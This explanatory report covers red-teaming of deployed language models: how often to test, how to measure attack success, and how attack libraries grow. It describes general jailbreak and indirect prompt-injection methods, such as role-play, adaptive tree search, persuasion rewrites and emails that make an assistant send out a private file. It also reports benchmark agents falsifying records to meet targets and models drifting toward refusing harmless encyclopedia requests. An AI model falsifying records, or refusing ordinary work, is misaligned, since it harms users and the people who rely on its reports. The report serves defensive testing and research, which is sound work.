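# Continuous red-teaming of deployed language models: how often to test, how attack libraries grow, and what it costs

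## What it means to test a deployed language model with attacks

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it on purpose to find its failures before a real adversary does. A language model is a program that has learned to write text from an enormous body of existing text. Companies that offer one to the public train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a fraud or a weapon, but the training does not always work. To find the cases where it fails, red-teamers act as a hostile user would and record the model's responses. Developers do much of this work before a release. It is harder to say what they should do afterwards, when the public is using the model and outsiders are attacking it too, and the answer depends on time and money as much as on technique.

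The term "red-teaming" comes from the US military, which ran Cold War simulations in the 1960s to try to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). Its use on language models dates from 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to attack another. The attacking model wrote half a million questions, a large chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text) marked 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%, as offensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) used people instead. They had 324 crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with models of several sizes and try to make them misbehave, then released 38,961 of the resulting attacks. Open testing tools came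 later. In May 2026 Microsoft added one called RAMPART, built on its earlier framework PyRIT, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026).

### The parts of a deployed system

People who open a chatbot are using more than a model. The model itself is a file of weights, the numbers set during training. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) count everything around the weights as part of the deployed system too, including prompts, safety policies, retrieval components, memory, tools, monitoring and the human operators. Any of these can change while the product's name stays the same.

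The system prompt, the instructions that the developer puts before each conversation, is the easiest to watch. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, periodically updates the one in its apps, according to its page *System prompts*. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, keeps a dated history of the published versions. It includes two changes to Claude Opus 4's prompt for which Anthropic issued no new version number. Claude Haiku 4.5 got a revised prompt in January 2026, three months after its first. Willison also found that, between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic added a long section forbidding the model to reproduce song lyrics in whole or in part. A tester who kept marking answers by the older prompt could pass an answer that the newer one forbids.

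The prompt can also differ from one customer to another. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats run on versions it does not publish. Its prompt updates do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. So two people who say they are using the same model may be using different systems, and a test of one system is only indirect evidence about the other.

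A guard is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs. It can block harmful answers that the model would otherwise give, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns that attackers can defeat such detectors too, and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it watches. Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed how much the protections around a model matter. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, in under 5% of sessions on average, while Anthropic lifted the safeguards in some areas for Mythos 5. Anthropic said that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that it was working to reduce these false positives. Tests of Fable 5 that month therefore measured safeguards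 that Anthropic already planned to change.

Tools let a model act, for example by searching the web, sending mail or running code. An agent is a system that uses tools over many steps to carry out a task. Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that has permission to write to a database. Adding a tool can therefore make a previously tolerable failure serious without any change to the model.

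Retrieved documents are the part the developer controls least. Many systems fetch web pages, files or emails when a question comes in and paste them into the model's input. These documents change whenever somebody edits a page or sends a message, and the testers are usually not told.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a tester takes a harmful request from a prepared list, such as one for help writing messages that trick a bank's customers into giving up their passwords. The system refuses the plain request, so the tester applies an attack, presenting the request as part of a role-play story. This kind of attack is a jailbreak, an input written to make a model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Role-play is one of many broad kinds of jailbreak. Others put the request into a form that the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as a less common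 language, and some come from an automated search.

The system answers, ideally with the same prompt, guard and tools that a customer would have. Then a judge, which can be a model or a person, decides whether the answer counts as a failure. A message ready to send counts as a failure, but a refusal does not, and neither does a story that mentions the fraud without giving usable help with it. The tester records the verdict and the versions of the system's parts, then moves on to the next attempt.

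Say the list holds 40 harmful requests and the tester makes five attempts on each, because a model's answer to the same input can vary from one run to the next. (Ganguli and colleagues dealt with that variation by showing their crowdworkers two replies at every turn, which doubled the chances of catching a bad one.) That makes 200 attempts. An automated judge flags nine answers, a person reads the nine and throws out three as false alarms, and six confirmed failures remain. The attack success rate is the number of confirmed harmful outcomes divided by the number of attempts:

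6 / 200 = 3%

Counting by request gives a different figure for the same run. If the six failures fell on six different requests, the attacks broke 6 of the 40, or 15%. If five fell on one request and the sixth on another, the attacks broke 2 of the 40, or 5%. All of these rates are legitimate, but readers could mistake 3% of attempts and 15% of requests for results from two different systems, so a published rate means little unless its author states the denominator. Six is also a small count, so the margin of error around the 3% is wide.

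The judge needs to be checked as carefully as the system under test. Perez and colleagues warned that classifiers may raise many false alarms or, worse, miss whole types of failure. To handle false alarms, they suggested treating the classifier's output as a list of candidates for people or other classifiers to check, as in the example. This doesn't help with failures that the judge never flagged. Lowering the threshold at which the judge flags an answer will recover some of those failures, but will also produce more false alarms for somebody to read. The results also depend on what "harmful" means. Ganguli and colleagues declined to define it and let each crowdworker decide, which works for collecting attacks but makes it harder to compare one month's score with the next.

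A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by being evasive. At every model size that Ganguli and colleagues tested, the hardest models to attack were those that drafted sixteen answers and kept the ones a scoring model rated least harmful. These models tended to resist attacks by giving evasive answers. The drawback of a low attack success rate can be over-refusal, which means declining or blocking a legitimate request, and a test made up only of attacks cannot measure it.

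In the password example, the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection, the attacker is somebody else, who hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to redirect what it does for its user. The user is then often the victim. NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" for instructions that the user types in. It attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, which means a model can mistake a sentence in a document for a command. The test follows the same steps, except that the judge may have to check what the system did, such as whether it forwarded a private file, because the tone of its reply reveals little.

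The tester in the example fixed the text of all 200 attempts beforehand. Real attackers tend to try something different after a refusal. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the target system's answers. This process can be automated. NIST describes an arrangement in which an attacker model writes an attempt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker model refines its next attempt accordingly. A system that fails on 3% of fixed attempts may fail far more often against an adaptive attacker. NIST cautions more generally that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can achieve.

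### Replay and search

Suppose the tester keeps the 200 attempts, labelled by type of harm and type of attack. This stored collection is called an attack library, and running it again unchanged against the current system is called replay. The tester knows in advance that a replay will take 200 answers, 200 verdicts, and a person's time to review whatever the judge flags. Replay can't find attacks that aren't in the library, but it is well suited to catching regressions, which are failures that were absent or repaired in an earlier version and appear in a later one. If the developer repairs the six failures in March, and a new system prompt in April brings two of them back, a replay will probably find them the same day.

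Search means spending effort, human or automated, on finding attacks that the library does not hold. The cost per finding is unknown at the start. A skilled person can work for a week and find nothing, or find one attack that gets past every protection the system has. The number of attacks people produce can also depend heavily on who takes part. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 of the crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. An internal team also cannot look for some failures, because they depend on a language or specialism that nobody on the team has. Microsoft gave this reason in July 2026 when it announced, in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, that it was funding 18 university laboratories on six continents and building a network of outside specialists.

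Automated search is cheaper per attempt but tends to produce repetitive attacks. When Perez and colleagues trained their attacking model with a reward for every offensive answer it drew, its success rate rose from 3.7% to more than 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it was generating variations on one successful line of questioning. A search's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how many different failures it has found, and someone has to count them. It also isn't comparable with the success rate of a replay, which measures how often a fixed collection of attacks succeeds against the system.

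Any attack found by searching can be added to the library, where testing it again costs almost nothing. Without these repeat tests, a programme has no cheap way to check whether earlier repairs still hold. But if it only replays the library and never searches for new attacks, it will slowly become a test of old ones.

### Four schedules

Cadence is how often a test runs, whether on a schedule or in response to an event. In release-only testing, a team attacks a new model before launch and then stops until the next launch. Calendar testing repeats the attacks on a fixed schedule, such as every week, month or quarter. Change-triggered testing runs whenever somebody changes part of the system, for example by rewriting the system prompt, retuning a guard or connecting a new tool. Always-on testing runs attacks, mostly automated, against the system or a copy of it around the clock.

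The schedules differ in exposure time, the time from when a failure becomes exploitable to when somebody repairs it. For example, the developer might edit the system prompt on 3 March and cause a jailbreak it had fixed to start working again. On 10 March, strangers might publish a new jailbreak that works on the system as it stands, so anyone can use it from that day.

A release-only team whose next model is due in June won't learn of either jailbreak before then unless an outsider reports it. A team that tests on the first of each month finds the returned jailbreak on 1 April, 29 days late, and finds the new one only if somebody has added it to the library or a search happens to reach it. The change-triggered team catches the returned jailbreak at once, perhaps even before the edit goes live. But it misses the new one, because nothing in its system changed on 10 March to trigger a test,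 and it would miss a hostile instruction in a retrieved web page for the same reason. An always-on team has a chance of catching both jailbreaks within hours or days if its search is good enough to find the new one, but it also pays for testing when there is nothing to find. On every schedule, the system stays exposed after the discovery until the repair is in place.

Official and commercial opinion leans towards testing more. NIST describes evaluations as measuring vulnerabilities "at a particular moment in time" and holds that continuous evaluation after deployment can help. In the announcement that Campus Technology covered, Microsoft wanted AI safety to be a "continuous engineering discipline rather than a periodic checkpoint". Neither statement specifies how often to test, and "continuous" could describe either a weekly replay of the attack library or a search that never stops. Teams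 can also mix schedules, such as replaying the library after every change and paying for a human search once a quarter. A developer with a limited budget needs to know how much each additional round of testing reduces exposure time, and whether spending the same money on a harder test before release or on faster repairs would reduce it more.

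## Why a test passed at release stops being reliable

A release test measures one system against the attacks its testers knew about, in the uses they had in mind. Its result can go out of date when the developer changes the system, attackers learn new methods, or people start using the system for something else. Replaying the attack library after each change helps with the developer's changes, but not with new methods or new uses.

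### The system changes under the same name

Outsiders can track changes to Anthropic's published system prompts, but they have to infer many other changes from a model's answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which one provider serves one model) every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible next words and looked for lasting shifts. They found about 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks, a hosting company, and 0.8 at Chutes, where they monitored 71 endpoints. The method detects any systematic change, including new hardware, and doesn't show whether a change made the model safer or less safe.

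A second method works even when the provider hides those probabilities. It uses prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two next words, because a slight change to the model will change which word it favors. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days, which found lasting changes on eight. One matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, another host, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. A company that builds on another company's model could use such checks to decide when to retest.

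Dai, Lurie and colleagues measured safety behaviour directly in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). Every two weeks they asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles on 421 social and political topics, and counted the refusals. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on one group of Israel-related articles rose from 20% to 60%. In early September GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards. OpenAI had announced no change of policy on abortion. These percentages are based on few articles (the 20% was two articles), and a model's answers vary by chance, so the researchers ran some of the prompts on GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It explicitly refused to repeat the article "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12 times, but never refused a control article on skilled workers,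 so the change was probably real, at least for abortion.

These were refusals of encyclopedia articles, so the drift was towards over-refusal. Testing only at release would miss drift in either direction. Developers don't intend every change. Chauvin and colleagues recall three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on X received a modified system prompt. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

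### New versions can be weaker, or weak in new places

The fullest comparison of recent models comes from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which published it in June 2026 and has since added a third model. Its researchers attacked Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A language model wrote the attacks, and a scoring model flagged apparent successes. Five frontier models then judged each flagged answer, and an attack counted as a success only if at least four agreed.

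The researchers used four families of attack but ran only two against all three models. Tree search is an adaptive attack in which the attacking model tries several versions of a request and refines the promising ones for up to three rounds. One-shot persuasion rewrites the request once to give it a plausible justification. The researchers made 15,652 attempts on each model with these two attacks, one per request per family. They also tried fixed text rewrites on the two older models, but these almost never worked.

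| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both families | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The newest model did worst. Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from returning no response to many of the prompts. Among attempts that drew an answer, tree search succeeded against Fable 5 about as often as against Opus 4.8, but the differences under persuasion remained.

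The models' weak points barely overlapped, so a team that based its defenses for Fable 5.1 on Opus 4.8's failures would have focused on the wrong areas. Opus 4.8 failed most on technical requests, with attack success rates of 26.7% for phishing and ransomware and 21.9% for developing software exploits. Both Fable models were at or near zero on these requests. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation (45.6%) and white-collar crime (31.7%). Fable 5 was the most robust overall but the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, success on child-safety requests under tree search fell from 10.17% to 5.49%, while persuasion became far more effective.

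The main caveat is that before the Fable 5.1 round, the researchers switched the attacking model from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its refusals removed to a newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model. A better attacker would raise Fable 5.1's rate even if Fable 5.1 were no weaker. The researchers reply that a stronger attacker should have helped about equally everywhere, but the gap was large under persuasion and small under tree search, and Fable 5.1 improved on child safety. They stand by the direction of the change but do not vouch for its size.

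This reply is reasonable but not decisive, because a newer attacker model might write more persuasive text, which would matter most in an attack that gets only one try. Rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, but the researchers haven't done that. The cleanest comparison in the study is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which faced the same attacker, and the newer model did better. That comparison also supports the finding that different models fail in different places. The ranking of Opus 4.8 against Fable 5.1 is less firm, because it reverses if one or two judges are enough to confirm a success. The study also left out production safeguards such as output filters, so its rates reflect the models more than the products.

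Other comparisons of successive versions are also mixed. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave nine newer models and their predecessors the same 40 tasks. Each task puts an agent under pressure to meet a target, such as a recruitment quota for a clinical trial, which it can do by falsifying records. No attacker is involved. The rate of violations rose in four of the nine pairs and fell in five. Only two changes were too large to attribute to sampling error. The rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

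Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran an automated search for attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. The success rates were 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3%, so the third generation was the easiest to break and the fourth the hardest. When Mitra replayed the attacks found on one generation against the others, only 1.4% to 7.9% produced harmful answers. Mitra treats the pattern as directional only, because the study used three runs per model and one small judge model.

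Over longer spans, models have generally become harder to jailbreak. *JailMeter* (2026) re-evaluated 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found generally lower success rates on newer models. *SoK* (2026) found that recent models were clearly more resistant than earlier ones among those released from 2023 to 2025, although some advanced attacks still succeed more than half the time. But *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) reports almost identical attack success rates for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5, at 10.7% and 11.3%. A developer can therefore hope for progress over several generations but can't count on it at the next release.

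An old test result probably carries over better to a new model that shares the old one's pretraining run than to one pretrained separately. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained three small base models on each of 25 datasets. They then gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, and measured how often each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts succeeded on the resulting 150 models. These success rates had a correlation of 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run, and 0.811 between models pretrained separately on the same data. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that did not.

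This suggests that a new pretraining run calls for a new search for attacks, even if the developer keeps the same data and safety training. The old attacks would still be worth replaying, since the prompts that most often broke one model broke a separately pretrained sibling about 93% as often. But the largest models in the study had one billion parameters, and real updates usually change the content of the safety training as well as its order, so the 0.984 figure may not hold for a commercial point release.

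A team that tests every release properly will catch weaknesses like these before launch. The version studies are therefore a reason to retest each new version, even when the number has only moved from 5 to 5.1, but they don't by themselves show that anybody needs to test between releases.

### Attackers learn

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with what it called the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model. It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. The directive came from the Department of Commerce, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody.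 The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had used a jailbreak to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic disputes that this was serious. It says that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic is not a neutral party, but it also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the original safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

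Even by Anthropic's account, release testing left open a bypass that became a national issue within three days. Nothing in that account suggests the system had changed in the meantime.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier to fix the problem. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. From 1 July, customers were using this changed system under the old name, although the launch tests had never measured its resistance to attacks or its rate of over-refusal.

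Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, observe that stronger safeguards push attackers towards more complex jailbreaks. Attackers can also improve an existing automated attack by swapping in a newer language model. The change of attacking model that makes the Italian results hard to interpret is an example. If a developer repeated its release test a year later with a newer attacking model, the attack success rate might rise even though the developer's system had not changed. Changing the attacking model would be a flaw in a scientific comparison, but the result would be useful to the developer because real attackers will have the newer model too.

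### The use changes

An assistant's job can change even if the model, the prompt and the guard stay the same. Suppose a company connects its assistant to an archive of internal documents and sets the permissions too loosely. Natanzi and Tang note that a user may then retrieve documents they have no right to see, even if the underlying model is safe. Tests run before the connection could not have found this failure, and the same is true of failures introduced by a new tool.

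A change of setting may affect how often an agent commits violations, even when its tools stay the same. Li and colleagues built 40 tasks, two of which are nearly the same technically. In both, an agent prepares research results that fall short of what somebody wants. Agents committed violations in 66.7% of runs when the results were for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when they were for a grant renewal. Each figure comes from at most 24 runs across a dozen models, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is too wide to ignore. A developer that had tested only the grant task would have had little warning of the violations in the journal task.

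New users bring new languages and new kinds of request. *Same Model, Different Weakness* compares US English with Mexican Spanish and warns against treating English results as representative. It also reports that the prompt scenario explained more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model did. An average can hide differences between languages. In the refusal study by Dai and colleagues, DeepSeek's model refused about 31% of the articles on topics sensitive in China whether the researchers asked in English or Chinese, but the topics it refused most often differed by language.

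A test run only at release misses any use that nobody anticipated when writing it, and rerunning the same attack library later misses those uses too. Someone has to notice when customers start using the model in a new way and write tests for it.

### The case for testing only at release

If neither the system nor the attack library has changed, repeating a test only adds more samples, which can still reveal rare failures. If a stored attack works once in a hundred tries, five tries at release have about a 5% chance of exposing it, and five tries every month for a year have about a 45% chance. Sixty tries on the day before launch would have given the same 45% chance, and the developer would have learned of the failure before any customer was exposed to it.

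A deep search can also find attacks that a light test misses. In Mitra's study, plain harmful requests succeeded between 4.6% and 11.3% of the time, depending on the Gemma generation. Each full search generated about 10,000 attempts in roughly four hours and kept the best attack for each combination of method and harm. Of the attacks it kept, 12.3% to 33.7% succeeded. The two sets of percentages are not strictly comparable, because the plain requests came from a fixed list while the search kept only its best attacks. The study also did not compare one deep search with many shallow ones of the same total cost. Still, a team that replayed only the plain requests every week would have kept missing most of what the search found.

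Putting more effort into the same method on the same requests soon produces few new successful attacks. In the Italian study, more than half of the tree-search successes against each Fable model came at the first step, and the yield had fallen sharply by the third. A deep test at release is therefore most useful when the extra effort goes into different methods, languages and uses.

The argument for testing once is strongest for a system that doesn't change, such as a small model that runs on a company's own computers with a fixed prompt, no tools and a narrow job. Its developer can reasonably spend most of the budget on one hard test before launch and replay the attack library only after changing something. But attackers can still develop new methods, so the developer needs a way to learn about them and try them.

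## How an attack library grows

Developers receive reports of new attacks from several sources, and often receive the same attack more than once. Someone has to turn these reports into library entries that can be rerun as tests. If they do it badly, the library gets longer without testing any more of the system.

### From a report to a library entry

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google collects attacks on Gemini in Workspace, its suite of office apps such as Gmail and Docs. Google keeps a central catalogue and fills it from four sources. Its human red-teamers act as realistic users and look for weaknesses. Automated systems generate attacks and keep revising them. Outside researchers earn rewards for reporting attacks, and Google invites some of them to live events where they can attack features before release.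 Staff also watch social media, blogs and press releases for attacks that others have published.

Each source has limitations. Automated systems tend to repeat whatever has already worked. Paid outsiders have a reason to look where the internal team didn't, but little reason to continue once they find something that earns a reward. A published attack may have been written for another company's product and may not work on Google's.

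Whatever its source, each attack goes through the same steps. Suppose a researcher reports an email that makes an assistant send a private file to a stranger. Google's reviewers try to reproduce the attack, because the result might be a fluke or depend on settings that only the researcher had. But a real attack can fail to reproduce. If it works one time in ten, five tries will all fail 59% of the time, and twenty will all fail 12% of the time. Gavish doesn't say how many tries Google makes.

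The reviewers also check for duplicates. Emails can use the same trick without sharing a sentence, and the same trick can have many names. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) collected attacks from 932 research papers and found Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a well-known automated method, under 29 names, so a team that matched entries by name alone could have stored it 29 times.

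Google then classifies the attack by technique and by impact. The technique label helps the team find related attacks, and the impact label helps it decide what to fix first. Iyer and colleagues built a similar public classification, arranged as a grid. The four rows are an attacker's possible goals: harmful output, control of the system's tools, private information, or a disrupted service. The six columns are methods, such as persuasion, disguised text, or instructions planted in outside data.

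Under the study's rules for borderline cases, an attack belongs in the first row if it succeeds when the model writes something harmful, and in the second if it needs the model to act, for example by calling a tool. These rules still leave some cases unclear. The email in the example steals information by making the assistant act, and the study's two annotators disagreed about which row to use for a similar attack that extracts documents from a retrieval system.

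Finally, Google assigns the entry to an owner. Without one, the library could keep growing while the failures in it stayed open.

One reported email is a weak test of a defense, because a filter could learn to block only that email. Google therefore uses a system called Simula to generate synthetic variants of each new attack, then trains and tests its defenses on them. Gavish says this has "boosted synthetic data generation by 75%", but doesn't say whether that means more variants or faster generation, or how many of the variants work. A variant can lose whatever made the original attack effective. If a team adds variants that don't work to its library, its attack success rate will fall even though it has fixed nothing.

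Google splits the synthetic data into training and validation sets so that it tests defenses on examples they haven't seen. If variants of the same email end up in both sets, a good validation score shows only that the defense recognizes a known attack in new wording. To learn whether the defense would stop a new technique, Google would have to keep every variant of some techniques out of the training set. Gavish doesn't specify how Google makes the split.

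### When a program decides what to admit

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) automates most of this work. It starts with a small library and the papers that describe its attacks. An agent searches an academic database for jailbreak papers from the past year and scores each one on how new the method is, how much it differs from attacks already in the library, and how well it reportedly worked. The agent turns the highest-scoring papers into attack proposals, and also creates its own by combining ideas from several papers.

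The agent then writes code for each proposal and tries it on part of HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. If the attack succeeds on more than 30% of them, it enters the library. Otherwise, the agent revises the code.

The library began with four attacks written by people. On Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, the system succeeded on 75% of requests with only those attacks, 78% with only the attacks the agent added, and 82% with both. The agent's attacks were therefore about as useful as the original four, but the small gain from using both suggests that the two sets mostly worked on the same requests.

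The 30% threshold suits a system designed to break a model in few attempts. It is less suitable for a library that a team replays to catch regressions, because it excludes attacks that rarely work today. An attack with a 5% success rate would almost certainly fail the trial, yet an attacker who made 14 independent attempts would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once. The attack is also worth replaying because a change to the system prompt might raise its success rate to 50%.

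The threshold also excludes narrow attacks. An attack that works on every fraud request and nothing else scores 10% if fraud makes up a tenth of the trial. Some attacks that are weak alone can be useful in combination. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the combinations their agent reused included attacks with low success rates alone. A stricter threshold would have excluded some of these attacks.

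A fixed threshold excludes the most attacks when the model is well defended. Zhou and colleagues ran three fixed attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which succeeded on 14%, 1% and 0% of requests. AutoRedTeamer with its full library reached only 28%. Under a 30% rule, the developer of a model like that would add almost no attacks to its library, just when successful attacks had become rare and valuable.

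Chance also matters near the threshold. One of the agent's additions, a simple rewording, succeeded 31% of the time on Llama-3.1-70B. In a trial of 50 requests, an attack with that true rate would score 30% or lower about half the time.

A team building a library of attacks to replay could instead add any confirmed attack that uses a technique the library lacks, record its success rate, and run attacks with low success rates less often. The team would also need sources other than papers, since AutoRedTeamer can draw only on published research.

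### What the open tools count

Teams without Google's resources can start from open-source tools, the best known of which are promptfoo, Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak. They can also add attacks that others have collected. 0DIN's *Probes*, for example, offers numbered releases of disclosed jailbreaks for tools such as garak.

According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, the open frameworks now offer hundreds of ways to transform a prompt, and the catalogue has grown too large for any operator to navigate fluently. The rate of growth is hard to establish because release notes list changes rather than totals, and each tool counts something different.

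Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* gave a total of 157 plugins in June 2026. Its *Red team Configuration* explains that plugins generate harmful inputs and strategies deliver them to the target, so the total is closer to a count of risks than a count of techniques. Some plugins, for example, test whether a chatbot mentions a company's competitors. Plugins can also range in scope from a single technique to a whole public dataset. Promptfoo added plugins for telecoms companies in January 2026, according to its *Release Notes*. This extended the tool to another industry but need not have involved any new way of attacking a model.

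Garak organizes its attacks into probes. In the release notes for version 0.12.0, NVIDIA (2025) lists three changes under "New plugins", but only one adds probes, for audio, and the other two reorganize existing code. According to earlier release notes, the developers separated payloads (the harmful content) from probes, so either can now grow without the other. Garak runs every available probe by default, so each new one makes the standard test longer.

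Counts of vulnerabilities and attack methods can differ widely even within one release. The notes for Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard v4.1.15* correct the documented number of vulnerabilities from over 1,300 to over 1,600 and add nine attack methods to the documentation. The vulnerabilities are mostly flaws in the software around models, so the vulnerability count is a poor measure of how many ways the tool can attack a model.

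### Prompts, variants and techniques

A prompt is a single text that a test can send, a variant is a reworked version of an existing attack, and a technique is a distinct way of getting past the system's defenses. Prompts are easy to multiply, since one technique applied to 40 harmful requests in ten languages gives 400 prompts in an afternoon. Variants take some computation and checking, and a new technique requires a person or program to find a new weakness.

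For example, Help Net Security reports that an agent from the security firm Dreadnode ran 674 attacks against Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours. The agent worked from 68 goals, three attack types and five transform variants, which multiply to 1,020 possible combinations. Running more of these combinations does not add new attack types.

More prompts help measure how often a known technique works, but they add little coverage. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two public collections of tests for agents, hold 1,054 and 629 cases, and Iyer and colleagues place all of them in the same two cells of their 24-cell grid. HarmBench, with 510 harmful requests and 18 attack methods, reaches four more cells. None of the six benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues examined has a standard test for the other 18. Some of those 18 cells cover attacks that increase the owner's bill. One such attack made models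 generate up to 46 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for) while still answering correctly.

Counting cells is also biased, because it gives a much-studied area the same weight as an obscure one. The benchmarks test six cells, which are 25% of the total but contain about 80% of the attack types in the study's taxonomy. A developer would do better to weight each cell by how much damage its attacks could do to the developer's product.

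Iyer and colleagues also provide the best available record of growth over time. They used a language model to extract every attack that a paper described and note whether the paper claimed it as new. The table omits the first half of 2023, for which they had only three papers. The figures for 2026 are incomplete because they last accessed their source database in April.

| Period | Attack mentions | Claimed as new | Share |
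|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% |
| First half of 2024 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% |
| Second half of 2024 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% |
| First half of 2025 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% |
| Second half of 2025 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% |
| First half of 2026 (part) | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% |

The share of new attacks has not fallen since 2024, so researchers don't seem to be running out of them. Iyer and colleagues conclude that about a fifth of newly reported attacks extend their taxonomy, but that seems too high given their own counts. After merging different names for the same attack, they were left with 2,521 distinct attacks, of which 1,133 still counted as new. These attacks fall into only 401 of the taxonomy's 507 types. At most 401 attacks can have been the first of their type, so at least 732 of the new ones, or about 65%, were variants of a type that already had an entry.

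But some of the types are very broad. Sixty of them hold ten or more distinct techniques each, and one holds 126 attacks that alter images. A manual check of 85 attacks also found that the extraction had missed nine, all lesser known, so the table may undercount new work. The number of techniques is clearly growing much more slowly than the number of attacks, but how much more slowly depends on how finely techniques are divided.

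### Estimating how many techniques are missing

How often testers have found each technique in an attack library gives some idea of how many techniques the library lacks. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of insect species in a rain forest. If nearly every insect they catch belongs to a species they have already caught many times, they have probably seen most of what their traps can catch. If many species have turned up only once, they have probably missed many others.

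*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this idea to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Each input corresponds to a captured insect, and each distinct behavior it triggers corresponds to a species. In an attack library, each confirmed find would correspond to an insect and each technique to a species.

Let n be the number of finds and f1 the number of techniques seen exactly once. The chance that the next find uses a technique not yet in the library is roughly f1/n, which statisticians call the Good–Turing estimate. To see why, suppose that technique i accounts for a share pᵢ of all finds. The next find is new if it uses a technique that all n earlier finds missed, which has probability

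Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The expected value of f1, the number of techniques seen exactly once, is Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected probability that the next attack uses an unseen technique is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, which is slightly smaller, so f1/n overestimates it slightly on average.

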